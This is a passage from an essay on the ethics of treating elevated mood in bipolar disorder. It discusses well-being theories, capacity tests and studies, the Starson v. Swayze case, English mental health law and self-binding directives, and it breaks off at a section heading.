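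According to Hawkins (2021), in *Theory without Theories*, medical ethicists often try to solve such problems by separating passing desires from enduring values. A patient who refuses an operation because he is briefly terrified may get more of what he really values if someone helps him through the fear. But both sets of Mr. M.'s goals keep coming back, so both endure in a way. His doctor could favor the goals he has more of the time, but which goals those are depends on how often he takes the drug. *Bipolar Disorder and Competence* goes further, arguing that a change of values can be brief and involuntary without invalidating the choices a person makes during it.

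Some desire theorists instead ask what a person would want if he were fully informed. This question is often useful when a patient has never tried a treatment. But Mr. M. has lived both ways several times and presumably knows more about them than his doctor does, and his preference still alternates. His current mood may distort his memory of the other state, but correcting his memory would not necessarily settle which life he preferred. His doctor eventually needs a view about which of his conflicting wishes has authority, and desire theory alone does not provide one.

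Hawkins's more basic objection is that people sometimes get exactly what they most want and are worse off for it, even from their own point of view. Mr. M. might write his plays and later conclude that the life he had longed for was lonely. A desire theorist could reply that he must also have wanted company. That may be true, but if the theorist always credits him with whatever desire would explain the disappointment, his desires no longer explain much about what is good for him.

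### Things that are good for him whether he wants them or not

Objective list theories, also called objectivism, avoid the problem of changing goals. They hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not he wants or enjoys them. Moore, Hope and Fulford think that any version that could apply to Mr. M. would carry a substantial risk of paternalism, or overriding his choices for his own good.

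The risk could arise because a list as general as "friendship and achievement" doesn't settle his case. He could have some of both in either life. The plays might be a greater achievement than the accounts, while his marriage might be closer if he stayed on lithium. Someone has to decide how much a marriage is worth compared with a play. A doctor might well use her own values to decide, and she could dismiss his protests by arguing that the marriage is good for him whether he wants it or not.

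But this objection is to what a doctor might do with the theory, and it doesn't show that the theory is false. Mr. M. might be better off on lithium even if nobody may force him to take it. A doctor could also use hedonism to override a patient, by telling him that the sum comes to +46. And an objectivist can include a person's control over his own life on the list, in which case forcing treatment on him would itself make his life worse in one respect.

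Hawkins also thinks that people are too quick to see paternalism here. In her view, a doctor may discuss what would be good for a patient, and may sometimes try to persuade him with good reasons, as long as she is respectful and he makes the final choice. Hawkins worries more about what she calls "welfare medicalism", the habit of assuming that whatever medicine normally aims at is best for the patient. A doctor with this habit might rank the absence of symptoms first and never ask about the plays.

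An objective-list theory also fits much of what patients say they value in their highs, such as achievement, creativity and better relationships. For a hedonist, these matter only if they make someone feel better, whereas an objectivist can say that a person who can no longer do his best work has lost something important even if he feels just as good. Kriegel describes a tormented poet of genius who is mostly unhappy but writes work that delights readers for centuries. Kriegel finds it hard to deny that the poet's life was good, though he is less sure that every meaningful but miserable life is good for the person who lives it.

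Objectivism also requires more than a patient's own report that an episode was valuable. To count as an achievement, the play has to be good, or at least finished. Porter quotes the philosopher Paul Lodge, who describes a feeling of "successful insight" at the heart of his own mania. A hedonist can value that feeling in itself, but an objectivist needs to know whether Lodge had understood anything, and could reach a different answer for each insight. On this view, a patient would lose less by giving up a mania in which he only believed he was brilliant than a hypomania in which he did excellent work. The theory therefore gives a doctor a reason to look at what the patient produced and to ask his friends what he was like, although she would still have to weigh what she found.

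### Feeling euphoric and being happy

The sum above treats euphoria as a large amount of what an ordinary good week contains. Some philosophers think happiness is something different, so a person could lose a lot of euphoria without becoming less happy. Haybron (2001), in *Happiness and pleasure*, argues that many pleasures do not contribute to happiness and that happiness is partly a disposition. In *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect* (2022), he gives the example of a propensity for relaxed or cheerful moods. Besser, in *The emotional state theory of happiness*, explains that feeling good can be fleeting, unstable and somewhat shallow, and that Haybron counts only the deeper or more "central" states as part of happiness.

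Haybron's theory doesn't support the claim that euphoria is always shallow. Hypomania can change how someone responds to nearly everything for days or weeks. While it lasts, the person has a very strong propensity for cheerful moods, and in this respect hypomania resembles happiness more than it resembles the pleasure of a good meal. But Haybron thinks the core of happiness is a sense of security and inner calm, and that absorption in what one is doing, and joy, come after it. A person in an elevated state may have plenty of joy and absorption but little calm. The good mood may also be fragile. Jamison, in a passage that Porter quotes, wrote that "inflammability" always lay "just the other side of exaltation".

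Under Haybron's theory, therefore, only some elevated states seem to count as happiness. Someone who is confident, productive and at ease for two weeks may well be happy during that time, while someone who is elated but driven, and furious when anyone slows him down, probably is not. The people Russell and Moss interviewed made a similar distinction.

Rossi (2018) disagrees with Haybron, arguing that happiness includes sensory pleasures but not propensities to have certain moods. On this view, which is much closer to hedonism, happiness is a balance of what a person actually feels, so euphoria counts for as long as it lasts.

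Kriegel takes the simpler view that people ordinarily call themselves happy when they have been in a good mood more often than not over a longish period. He counts euphoria as a good mood, so a high contributes to happiness, but a few wonderful weeks can't make up for a bad year. The untreated man in the table has 60 good weeks out of 100, and the treated man has 82. A man without the depressions has 100 good weeks on or off the drug, and treatment only makes him less intensely happy. Kriegel also argues that a happy life is a good one even if the person never achieves anything. So he could agree that this last man loses something by taking lithium and still think that the man has a good life on it.

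The Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner holds that being well off means being satisfied with one's life, provided the satisfaction is "authentic", meaning that it is informed and really one's own. Someone in an elevated state might be delighted with his life only because he does not know how much he has spent. On this view, his satisfaction would be little evidence of how well off he is.

It is harder to say whether Jamison's satisfaction was informed. She wrote that she couldn't worry about money when she was high, even if she tried. Porter reads this to mean that she knew her money was limited but that this knowledge did not affect her decisions. She had the facts, but she would probably have felt less satisfied if they had affected her in the usual way. If being informed requires the facts to affect a person in that way, much of the satisfaction in full mania would fail Sumner's test. A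 good deal of the satisfaction in hypomania might pass it, especially in someone like Mr. M., who has been through it before and is not obviously deceived about anything.

It is also unclear which satisfaction is really Mr. M.'s own. Haybron (2008) argues in *Happiness, the self and human flourishing* that well-being consists in fulfilling one's own nature, and that authentic happiness is part of this. On his view, lithium makes Mr. M. worse off if he is by nature a playwright whom it turns into an accountant, and better off if he is by nature an accountant whom the illness turns into a playwright, but neither theory determines which he is.

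These accounts do weaken one argument against treatment, that a patient who says he is happiest when he is high must be right. In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness*, Haybron rejects an assumption he calls "Personal Authority", which he traces to the Enlightenment, and points to how often people fail to achieve happiness. Mr. M. could be mistaken about how happy he is when he is high, but he could also be mistaken about his medicated periods, and his doctor has even less access to how those feel.

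### Does it matter whether mild mania is an illness?

Moore, Hope and Fulford also considered approaches based on autonomy, rationality, personal identity and illness, and found no straightforward answer in any of them. They concluded that philosophy could still help doctors by showing how important it is to be sensitive to a patient's wishes and values.

Adding up Mr. M.'s good and bad weeks assumes that they belong to the same person. Hope discusses a man with dementia whose wife says that he is no longer the man she married. He might literally be a different person, the same person with a changed personality, or only partly the same person. Hope thinks these descriptions have different moral implications and finds none entirely satisfactory. If Mr. M. were literally a different person when elevated, it would be misleading to subtract one man's bad weeks from another man's good ones, and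 lithium would benefit the accountant but harm the playwright. That description seems too extreme for someone who remembers both states and lives with the results of both. But if he is only partly the same person, it becomes more questionable to add up all his weeks as though they belonged to one man.

The philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt replied to the paper by approaching the case through a theory of health. He separated three questions:

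1. *Is mild mania a disease or illness?* He thinks it is.
2. *Does it significantly reduce Mr. M.'s health?* He suggests ways to work this out, but says that a complete answer would require a deeper look at Mr. M.'s state of mind and general situation.
3. *Should a doctor recommend lithium to him?* This does not follow even if the answer to both of the other questions is yes, because other considerations matter too, especially ethical ones.

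His separation of illness from treatment is persuasive. A condition can be an illness and do little harm, and a harmful illness can still be better than the available treatment. A doctor therefore needs to do more than show that hypomania is a symptom of bipolar disorder to justify preventing it, though people often argue as if that were enough. Nordenfelt holds that a man who feels wonderful can also be ill, and he defended this view in a later exchange with the philosopher Bjørn Hofmann. Hofmann objected that it leaves out the individual's own voice. Nordenfelt replied that he makes room for it through the idea of "vital goals", roughly the things a person needs to achieve to be at least minimally happy in the long run.

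For Mr. M. this brings back the problem with desire theory. Mild mania reduces his health if his vital goals include the marriage and the house, because it makes them harder to achieve, but lithium might be the greater obstacle if his goals include writing plays. The requirement of long-term happiness means his doctor can investigate, for example, whether his life as a playwright can last for years or always collapses after a few months. But if he could keep up either life, his vital goals would not settle the question.

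Fulford would probably question whether anyone can decide that mild mania is an illness before considering whether it is bad. *Hypomania*, an article about how psychiatrists use the word, cites him on the value judgment involved in calling hypomania an illness. If the diagnosis already includes a judgment that the state is bad for people, a doctor can't use it as neutral evidence that Mr. M. needs treatment. Nordenfelt's conclusion still holds, though, because a state can be bad for someone without being bad enough to justify lithium.

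### Is "well-being" the right thing to ask about?

In another reply, David Seedhouse questioned the concept of well-being itself, as his title, *The Trouble With Well-Being* (1994), suggests. If the concept is confused, it is unsurprising that three theories failed to explain it, and a doctor should not wait for a fourth theory.

Mitchell and Alexandrova (2020) develop related doubts in *Well-Being and Pluralism*, which defends a pluralism that allows for diversity both in the concept of well-being and in the ways of studying it. A pluralist might say that Mr. M. is better off without lithium in his creative work and worse off in his marriage, and that there is no further fact about whether he is better off overall. This may describe his situation accurately, but he still has to decide whether to take lithium, because it would affect both his marriage and his plays.

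Unlike Alexandrova, Hawkins thinks there is a single concept of well-being, but she finds the three standard theories of it too abstract to be of much use in medicine. She proposes that doctors start with parts of a good life that hardly anyone disputes and ask how each treatment would affect them. In Mr. M.'s case, a doctor might ask how long he stays depressed after a high, whether he finishes what he starts, and whether he has friends in both states. If a patient is depressed for 40 weeks out of 100 and a drug would prevent most of those weeks, the answers are likely to favor treatment on any of the three theories. The answers are least likely to settle the matter for a patient who has no depressions, does good work in both states and has friends in both.

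## Can someone in an elevated state validly refuse treatment?

If nobody can show that Mr. M. would be better off on lithium, the obvious solution is to let him decide. Most legal systems let patients decide about most medical treatment if they have decision-making capacity, the ability to make the particular decision themselves. A patient who refuses lithium while he is well usually has this capacity, even if his doctor disagrees with the choice. It is harder to tell whether a manic patient can validly refuse, because the mania that lithium would end may be causing the refusal.

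### What a capacity test asks

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, contains a typical test. A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves him unable to do any one of these things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain it for long enough to decide
- use or weigh it in deciding
- communicate the decision

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. An unwise decision does not by itself show a lack of capacity. To have capacity under some other laws, including Ontario's, the patient must be able to "appreciate" the consequences, which roughly means applying the information to himself.

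Mania most affects the ability to "use or weigh" information. Suppose a doctor warns a manic woman that without treatment she will probably run up debts, as she did last time. She repeats the warning accurately, still remembers it an hour later, and says clearly that she doesn't want the drug. But she gives the warning no weight, because she is certain this time will be different. Another woman might say the same words after weighing the debts and deciding the high is worth them.

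*Misevaluating the Future* (Owen, Martin and Gergel, 2018) describes two ways a doctor can misjudge capacity. "Cognitive bias" means testing only memory and comprehension, so the woman who ignores the debts passes. "Outcome bias" means treating the refusal itself as evidence of incapacity, so the woman who weighed them fails. A doctor who tries hard to avoid one mistake can easily make the other.

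### How many manic patients have capacity

In 2008 a British team led by the psychiatrist Gareth Owen published a study that assessed psychiatric in-patients with a structured interview called the MacArthur test. Of the 36 manic patients, 97% lacked the capacity to decide about their treatment. The philosopher Samuel Director collects this and other results in *Bipolar Disorder and Competence*. Another source, *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, used the assessments that clinicians had recorded in patients' notes.

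| Patients | Assessment | Lacked capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 36 manic in-patients (Owen's team, 2008) | MacArthur interview | 97% |
| 50 manic in-patients (Beckett and Chaplin, 2006) | Interview about four abilities | 62% |
| Involuntary bipolar in-patients in Italy (2018) | MacArthur interview | 68% fell short of "high" capacity |
| 232 hospital admissions with bipolar disorder | Clinicians' recorded judgments | 69% |

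These rates are high even for psychiatric wards. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* cites a review of 37 studies in which a median of 29% of psychiatric patients lacked capacity for treatment decisions.

Director adds a 2009 paper by Owen's team, in which 22 of 23 manic patients lacked capacity, and calculates that about 26% of manic patients across the research were competent. This figure is shaky. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*, a review of this research, lists the 2009 paper as a secondary analysis, so Director has probably counted some patients twice. Director also includes the Italian study, which did not report how many of its patients were manic and how many were depressed. Without these two studies, 20 of 86 patients (23%) were competent. That is close to Director's figure, but it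 combines a group in which 3% were competent with one in which 38% were, so it doesn't represent either group.

Those two results may differ because of the interviews. Beckett and Chaplin assessed whether patients could retain information, understand it, reason and communicate a decision. They did not separately assess whether patients could apply the information to themselves, so someone who recited the risks but ignored them might have passed. Director also cites a short test of general mental functioning on which 47 of the Italian patients averaged 26.7 out of 30, which is close to normal. But a patient can do well on such a test and still give the risks of mania no weight.

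The recorded judgments have a different weakness, because clinicians documented an assessment in only about 12% of the bipolar admissions, presumably the ones that worried them, and some of those patients were depressed.

A failed test also doesn't always mean the patient lacks the capacity to decide. *Bipolar Mania and Capacity to Consent* reports that manic people had trouble understanding and appreciating what it means to take part in research, but that teaching corrected some of these deficits. So a doctor who explains lithium once, quickly, to a patient with racing thoughts hasn't yet learned much about that patient's capacity.

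Many severely manic patients in hospital therefore lack capacity, perhaps nearly all of them. But all these studies took place in hospitals, most people with hypomania are never admitted to one, and nobody has measured capacity in people like Mr. M.

### A future with nothing bad in it

In *Manic temporality* (2018), Martin, Gergel and Owen tried to find out what goes wrong when people with mania weigh a decision. Owen asked 12 people with acute mania open questions about their past, present and future, in interviews of about an hour. All 12 could describe earlier manic episodes. One remembered walking naked to the shops for milk and cigarettes and being arrested. Many knew their own warning signs. One of them, who mentioned 35 years of episodes, listed loud music, shopping and irritability.

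Yet all 12 patients, who were in hospital with a diagnosis of mania, denied that they were currently manic. One claimed to be "the king of bipolars" but described the current phase as level. Almost all denied that they would have another episode. They described the future as wonderful but gave hardly any details. One foresaw palm trees, whitewashed buildings and hot sun.

Martin and colleagues explain this with an idea from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, that we sense what is coming before we form any definite expectation, as when we hear half a tune. They propose that a manic person senses the entire future as good and judges new evidence against that feeling. On their account, the person still remembers the arrest accurately but no longer takes it as a warning. The person also can't accept being manic now, because that would mean expecting trouble.

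Martin and colleagues argue that the participants' very good mood did not simply make everything look good, since they still remembered parts of their past as painful. The participants also kept their general ability to reason. One of them mentioned, unprompted, the need to pay for a television license that week.

If this account is right, it explains how a patient can recite the risks and give them no weight. Owen and colleagues argue that choosing between treatment and no treatment requires being able to imagine either turning out badly. They want doctors to check whether the patient sees the future as fixed and no longer counts past episodes as evidence, instead of judging whether the decision is sensible. They found the reverse in six severely depressed patients, who saw their future as fixed and bleak. One agreed that treatment had worked before but was sure it could not work again.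 Six people with milder depression also expected a bleak future but could still imagine treatment improving it.

The evidence comes from a few very ill people, chosen partly because they were articulate. There was no healthy comparison group, and nobody was hypomanic. Some patients may have denied being manic because they thought admitting it to a psychiatrist would keep them in hospital. That would explain the denials better than it explains the palm trees.

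Owen and colleagues raise a further difficulty themselves. A religious believer who is certain of salvation also sees a future that can only end well, and nobody concludes that she can't make medical decisions. But she can still expect to be ill next week if she stops taking her insulin. A fixed view of the future seems to threaten capacity only when it blocks information that matters to the treatment decision.

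### The case that many manic people are competent

Director thinks that doctors should not presume incompetence in mania. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Adults may make their own decisions unless someone can show that they are not competent to do so.
2. Mania impairs reasoning, but some manic patients pass the tests, so the impairment isn't always severe enough to remove competence.
3. The research covers people in hospital, who are probably the most impaired, so more manic people are competent than it suggests.
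4. Mania also changes what people value, but a change of values does not invalidate consent merely because it is brief, involuntary or not based on reasons.
5. Mania therefore doesn't settle whether someone is competent, and doctors should assess each person individually.

He defends the fourth step with examples. A conservative Christian loses his faith after a friend dies, sleeps with several people, and regains his faith within weeks. He had still consented to the sex. Bertrand Russell realized on a bicycle ride that he no longer loved his wife, and his decision to divorce was still his own. A thrifty man is overcome by the sight of a $500 steak, orders it, and regrets it when the bill comes, but the restaurant does not rob him by charging for it.

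Director accepts the uncomfortable consequence that if his imaginary patient Josh is manic but competent, a stranger may take the money Josh wants to give away, although a friend would have a duty to refuse it.

Kane (2024), in *What it is like to be manic*, replies that Director overlooks the inflexible experience of the future, which impairs a person's ability to value things. This is a serious objection to the steak example, because the man in the restaurant can see that the bill will hurt when he orders, while someone in full mania may be unable to picture the bill as bad. A steak is also a small matter, and *Assisted dying requests from people in detention* notes that the law and medicine generally demand more before accepting a decision with severe and lasting consequences.

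Director could accept Kane's mechanism and tell doctors to check for it in each patient. The two would then disagree mostly about how many patients it affects. If nearly every severe mania fixes the future in this way, as the interviews suggest, few patients on a ward will be competent, and Director's "many" competent patients will have to be people in milder states, which nobody has studied. His conclusion that doctors should assess each person individually holds in either case.

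### Reasons that feel urgent

In *Agency and the Manic Point of View*, Porter bases a defense of manic agency on his claim that ordinary reasons feel like demands in mania. Urgent reasons rightly override others. For example, a driver who sees a child run into the road should brake without deliberating. On Porter's account, a manic person who acts at once is likewise responding to reasons as they appear to her, and her behavior makes sense from her point of view.

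*Mania, Urgency, and the Structure of Agency* concludes that mania reorganizes agency but leaves intact the basic capacities that autonomy depends on. It argues that a greater threat is other people's failure to recognize that the manic person has a point of view. If others treat a person only as a bundle of symptoms, that person can't raise an objection or even recommend a book.

A capacity test assesses whether someone can weigh information, and Porter has described a state in which urgent reasons stop people from weighing it. A driver who braked for every shadow would be responding to reasons as they appeared to him, but he couldn't drive. Porter may be right that a manic person remains an agent who deserves a hearing, but that person may still be unable to make the decision about treatment.

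On his account, doctors can still usefully check whether the refusal comes from the urgency. A woman might feel that she must finish her novel tonight and refuse a sedative for that reason alone. She might also refuse lithium because it dulled her for two years, an objection she has raised many times when well. The urgency gives a doctor much less reason to doubt that objection, even if she repeats it while manic.

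### Starson v. Swayze

The best-known court case on the subject concerned Scott Starson, who objected to what the drugs proposed for him were meant to do. Starson had no formal training in physics, but he published in the field and physicists admired his work. He had been in and out of psychiatric hospitals since 1985, most often with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. In 1998, after a court found him not criminally responsible for making death threats, he was detained in an Ontario hospital. His doctors proposed antipsychotics, mood stabilizers and other drugs. He refused them all but was willing to have psychotherapy.

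He said earlier drugs had slowed his thinking so much that he could not do physics. He also rejected the normality they were supposed to restore, which he called "so boring it would be like death".

Ontario law presumes a patient is capable. The doctor must prove that the patient is unable to understand the relevant information or to appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of the decision. In January 1999, a board of a psychiatrist, a lawyer and a community member found Starson incapable. It thought his denial of illness was "almost total" and he therefore couldn't relate the information to himself. A judge overturned the finding, and an appeal court agreed with her. The Supreme Court of Canada, in *Starson v. Swayze* (2003), upheld her decision by six votes to three.

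Justice Major, writing for the majority, held that a patient does not have to accept a diagnosis or call his condition an illness, but must be able to recognize that it may be affecting him. Starson had told the board that he had shown symptoms people would consider manic and that he still had mental problems to work on. He knew that the drugs were supposed to slow his brain, and his doctor confirmed this. The evidence that they would help him was weak, since one doctor called it "unclear" whether he would function normally on them. Nobody had asked him at the hearing whether he understood that he might get worse without treatment. Major concluded that the board had let its view of Starson's best interests influence its finding.

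Chief Justice McLachlin, dissenting, agreed that best interests were irrelevant and that a patient may reject a diagnosis. But she thought the court only had to decide whether the board's conclusion was reasonable, and that there was ample evidence for it. Starson had insisted that medication had no benefits and that refusing it carried no risk. He called a longer stay in hospital a "hypothetical situation that will not occur" and expected to return to a life even better than before. When his doctor asked about his manic symptoms, he replied that he was working on physics that would make a starship possible. Given these views, McLachlin thought it pointless to ask him whether he might get worse.

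Starson's expectations for his untreated life resemble the all-good future that Martin and colleagues later described. But he could certainly imagine a bad future, because he expected one on the drugs. Nobody asked him the question that would have best tested whether he could also imagine things going badly without them. Major was right to count this as a gap in the doctors' case, since they had to prove incapacity. McLachlin may well have guessed his answer correctly.

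### Is "lack of insight" a finding or a disagreement?

Starson's doctors said he did not understand that he was ill, which psychiatrists call lacking insight. Owen and colleagues cite evidence that insight is a good guide to capacity in mania but a poor one in severe depression. They suggest that a manic person can't fit illness into a future he sees as entirely good, while a severely depressed person readily believes he is ill and refuses treatment because he thinks nothing can help.

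Part of that link may come from how insight is defined. If insight includes recognizing a need for treatment, anyone who refuses a drug because he thinks he doesn't need it automatically lacks insight. His doctor can't then use the lack of insight as separate evidence that the refusal is invalid.

A doctor could write "poor insight" in three different cases, but only the first is clearly a clinical finding. A man who claims to sleep eight hours a night, when the nurses see him pacing until five, is wrong about a fact. If he admits that he sleeps three hours and talks fast but won't call this an illness, he may only be rejecting the word, or the judgment that the state is bad for him. If he accepts the word and still prefers the state to lithium, he and his doctor disagree about what matters in life.

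Starson remarked that only psychiatrists said he had an illness, and one of his doctors inferred from this that he was unaware of his condition. Major was right that the remark showed only a disagreement about how to describe his mind. McLachlin had better grounds for relying on his claim that refusing medication carried no risk, because that claim concerned what would happen to him.

The interviews by Martin and colleagues are the best evidence that lack of insight can be a real impairment. If a person knows the early signs of mania from decades of experience but denies being manic while showing them, he is mistaken by his own standards. A doctor can point this out without relying on any theory of mental health.

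In *Delusions and Personal Autonomy*, Ayob discusses people who endorse their delusions on reflection, sometimes even when they are no longer psychotic. Someone might believe that trees speak to him and value the communion with nature this gives him. Ayob argues that a value-neutral theory of autonomy can't imply that such a person necessarily fails to govern his own life, because that conclusion requires ranking responsiveness to evidence above meaning and fulfillment, which is a value judgment.

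She is probably right that no capacity test is free of values. But the value judgment in the legal test is fairly modest, since the test only requires a person to be responsive to information about the decision at hand. The man could keep believing in his trees and still have the capacity to refuse lithium, as long as he could take in what was likely to happen without it.

Doctors would also make the idea of insight more credible if they applied it to patients who agree with them. A manic patient who willingly takes a drug may understand it no better than one who refuses it. In *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, more than half of the voluntary patients whom clinicians assessed lacked capacity.

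### When the law overrides a capable refusal

After winning in court, Starson could refuse the drugs, but he remained in detention and his condition grew worse. According to *Treatment Delayed*, by Solomon, O'Reilly and colleagues, he came to believe that if he ate or drank too much, someone would torture his son, who did not exist. His weight fell to 118 pounds and his kidneys were close to failing. In the spring of 2005, after he had spent nearly seven years in detention without treatment, the board again found him incapable, and his substitute decision-maker consented to treatment for him. On the antipsychotics that his doctors had proposed years earlier, he began to eat, talk to staff and look after himself, and by August he was dramatically better.

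This counts against the majority's doubt that the drugs would help, though the improvement was in eating and talking to staff, and what he had feared losing was his ability to do physics. It does not show that he lacked capacity in 1999, because a capable person can make a disastrous choice. Some of the delay came from Ontario's rule that doctors can't start treatment while a patient's appeal is pending. Even if the Supreme Court had sided with the doctors in 2003, he would have gone five years without treatment, and they would have had to reassess him.

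Solomon and colleagues think the same thing could not have happened in most other Commonwealth countries, where a doctor can treat a detained patient despite a capable refusal. British Columbia went further than most by deeming detained patients to have consented to treatment. In 2016, Focus on Victoria reported on a legal challenge to that rule. A lawyer for the plaintiffs objected to a doctor imposing treatment alone, with no checks, but not to all forced treatment.

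In England and Wales, an adult with capacity can refuse heart surgery even if he will die without it, but he cannot always refuse treatment for a mental disorder. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, doctors can detain someone with a mental disorder, whether or not he has capacity, if the disorder is serious enough and he needs to be in hospital for his own health or safety or to protect others. They can then give him drugs for the disorder against his will for up to three months. After that, they need either his consent or the approval of an independent doctor, who can approve the treatment even if the patient has capacity and refuses.

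Treating the two refusals so differently is hard to justify. Danger to other people does not fully explain it, because the English power also covers patients who endanger only themselves. A better defense starts from Starson's seven years. *Human Rights and the Involuntary Psychiatric Patient*, a thesis about his case, contrasts the freedom to refuse a drug now with the freedom a patient could regain through treatment. If the choice is between a few weeks of forced medication and years on a locked ward, overriding the refusal may leave a person freer overall. This argument holds only if the drug works and the detention is justified. It does not apply to a man who lives at home and stops lithium because he misses his highs. English doctors cannot force him to take it unless they first detain him.

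Parliament has kept the power to override a capable patient's refusal but narrowed it. The Mental Health Act 2025, which became law in October 2025, amends the 1983 Act and raises the threshold for detention to a risk of serious harm. Except in urgent cases, doctors will need a compelling reason to give a drug that a capable patient refuses, and an independent doctor will have to certify that reason. When the Act passed, the government expected to take about ten years to bring all of it into force.

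## Should the calm self be able to bind the elated one?

When a doctor overrides a refusal, the dispute is usually between doctor and patient, but people with bipolar disorder can also disagree with themselves. Suppose a patient, Ruth, is well in March and tells her psychiatrist that she never wants another mania. She asks him to give her an antipsychotic if one starts, even if she objects. In June she is sleeping three hours a night, and she objects. She remembers exactly what she said in March, but she thinks she was half asleep then and is now awake. By September she is well again and says that she was ill in June.

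Whichever opinion Ruth holds, she can explain why the other is mistaken. Her psychiatrist can't settle the matter by asking what she wants, because her answer depends on the month. If he sides with her March opinion, he needs a better reason than his own agreement with it.

### What could give the calm view more authority

When she is well, Ruth may make better use of what she knows. She can look back on whole episodes, including the debts. The manic patients Martin and colleagues interviewed also remembered their earlier episodes, but they no longer took them as warnings. So Ruth's forecasts in March deserve more trust than those in June. But she could be right in March about the harm a high will do and still be no better at judging what it is worth, since she is only remembering it then. And in a mild hypomania she may forecast as well as she ever does.

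The calm view also tends to last longer, but that doesn't give it more authority. Judd and colleagues' bipolar II patients were depressed slightly more often than they were well, so if duration gave a view authority, their depressed view would have more than their calm one. Hardly anyone thinks a woman's belief that she is worthless becomes more credible because she holds it for most of the year.

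A more promising reason is that the calm view fits the rest of Ruth's life. Porter distinguishes "longitudinal" values, which persist for years, from "episodic" ones, which last about as long as a mood. If Ruth has wanted to teach since she was twenty and wants to found a religion only in June, her wish to teach should count for more. But some people have no longitudinal values, and Mr. M. had two sets of goals that kept returning. Porter also cites James, a member of a peer support group, who said that his illness was always relevant to what he did but never fully explained it. James could not find a set of values that his illness had not affected.

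Many people say instead that the calm self is the real one. In a UK survey by Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, one respondent wrote that during a high or low "we are not ourselves". Jamison, less sure, wondered whether her manic or depressed feelings were really her, and decided on "a bit of both, hopefully much that is neither". In June, Ruth would say she has finally become herself. Unless someone can identify Ruth's real self without relying on how she feels at the time, this idea adds little to the argument about lifelong values.

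### Does later gratitude settle it?

By September Ruth has been through both the mania and the treatment, so one could argue that her verdict should decide the matter. The American psychiatrist Alan Stone's "thank-you theory" of paternalism allows a doctor to override a refusal if the patient lacks the capacity to refuse and the treatment is likely to help, on the assumption that she would thank the doctor once she recovered. The doctor has to act before knowing whether she will, so it matters how often patients approve afterward.

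Researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London followed up 94 psychiatric patients who had lacked capacity on admission. After about a month, they tested the patients' capacity again and asked whether the doctors had made the right decisions for them. Of the 35 who had regained capacity, 29 (83%) said yes. Of the 59 who had not, 49 answered and 20 of those (41%) said yes. Involuntary treatment made no clear difference, and 19 of the 21 patients who had regained capacity after it agreed that the doctors had decided for them when they needed it.

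This is fairly reassuring about emergency treatment, but it doesn't show that patients were glad to lose a high. The patients had various diagnoses, and a patient can agree that doctors had to stop his mania and still hope for a hypomania later. Some may also have given the answer they thought would get them home sooner, although the interviewer told them their answers would not affect their treatment.

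Other results are less favorable. In a larger British study, only 40% of patients thought a year later that their involuntary admission had been justified, though nobody had tested whether they had capacity when they answered. Cherry (2010), in *Non-Consensual Treatment is (Nearly Always) Morally Impermissible*, quotes a paper by Olsen that collects smaller studies. In one, six of 15 people who had been involuntarily committed said they would never commit anyone else. In another, only half of 24 patients agreed within a week of being secluded that it had been necessary. Olsen concluded that either doctors can't count on patients thanking them later or much forced treatment is unethical.

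The theory would have a problem even if every patient said thank you, because the treatment may produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. If a drug made people more agreeable, their agreement would be no evidence that the doctor had been right to give it. The Maudsley figures have a related weakness, because patients could pass the capacity test only if they applied information about their illness and treatment to themselves. Someone who still insisted that she had never been ill would have found it harder to pass, and if she failed, her disapproval would not have counted against the 83%.

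That doesn't make all later approval worthless. Education also tends to make people glad they had it, and nobody dismisses their opinion for that reason. The value of the approval depends on what it is based on. If Ruth says in September that she had not slept for six nights and had given away her car, she is citing facts that were true in June and that anyone can check. If she says only that being calm feels better, she is reporting the preference that the drug restored.

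If the psychiatrist had left Ruth alone in June, she might have thanked him warmly in July, while still elated, for trusting her. A defender of the thank-you theory would reply that thanks count only from someone who has recovered her capacity. That is a good reply if she is severely manic. But if she is hypomanic and still has capacity, her July thanks and her September thanks both count, and the theory gives no way to rank them.

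### Ruling a moment and ruling a life

So far the question has been which of Ruth's views should prevail. Porter (2022), in *Bipolar Disorder and Self-Determination*, argues that a person can govern herself in two ways, which he calls wide-scope and narrow-scope self-determination, and that only one of them means making one view prevail for years.

| | Across a life (wide scope) | At a moment (narrow scope) |
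|---|---|---|
| What she protects | Her earlier plans and promises | Acting on the reasons she sees now |
| How she might live | A strict timetable, suspicion of sudden enthusiasms, a self-binding directive | Flexible hours, projects that can wait for months, friends who tolerate long silences |
| What it costs her | Weeks of acting against her current judgment | Long projects that collapse, and people who can rely on her less |

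The first way is familiar, because people generally admire someone who finishes what she starts. Porter thinks they overlook its drawback. If a directive holds Ruth to her March plan throughout June, the plan succeeds, but she spends that month acting for reasons she no longer accepts. If this happens twice a year for decades, a good part of her life will consist of interruptions that she can't fit into any account of who she is.

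One objection to the second way is that it is just weakness of will. Porter replies that how readily a person should revise her plans depends on her circumstances. Someone whose sense of what matters shifts several times a year will break many of her commitments whatever she does. If she judges herself by a standard suited to steadier people, she will fail repeatedly and may conclude that making plans is pointless. A painter who puts a canvas aside for two months and then picks it up again has changed her mind twice without losing the painting.

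Porter doesn't recommend one way over the other, and he expects most people to mix them. So a person with bipolar disorder can live autonomously without living like someone whose moods are stable. Ruth might bind herself to strict rules about money but leave her working hours open.

Porter's argument is more convincing for hypomania than for full mania. He borrows from the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska the view that a person governs herself at a given moment only if she could still reflect on her reasons. Porter thinks people in elevated states usually can. But a patient who can't take seriously the possibility that things will go badly has lost an important part of that ability. Other people also bear the consequences, since a husband can't ignore the mortgage for two months. Still, a person who knows all this might decide, while well, to leave her future elated self some freedom, and that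 decision would itself be a plan for her whole life.

### How a self-binding directive works

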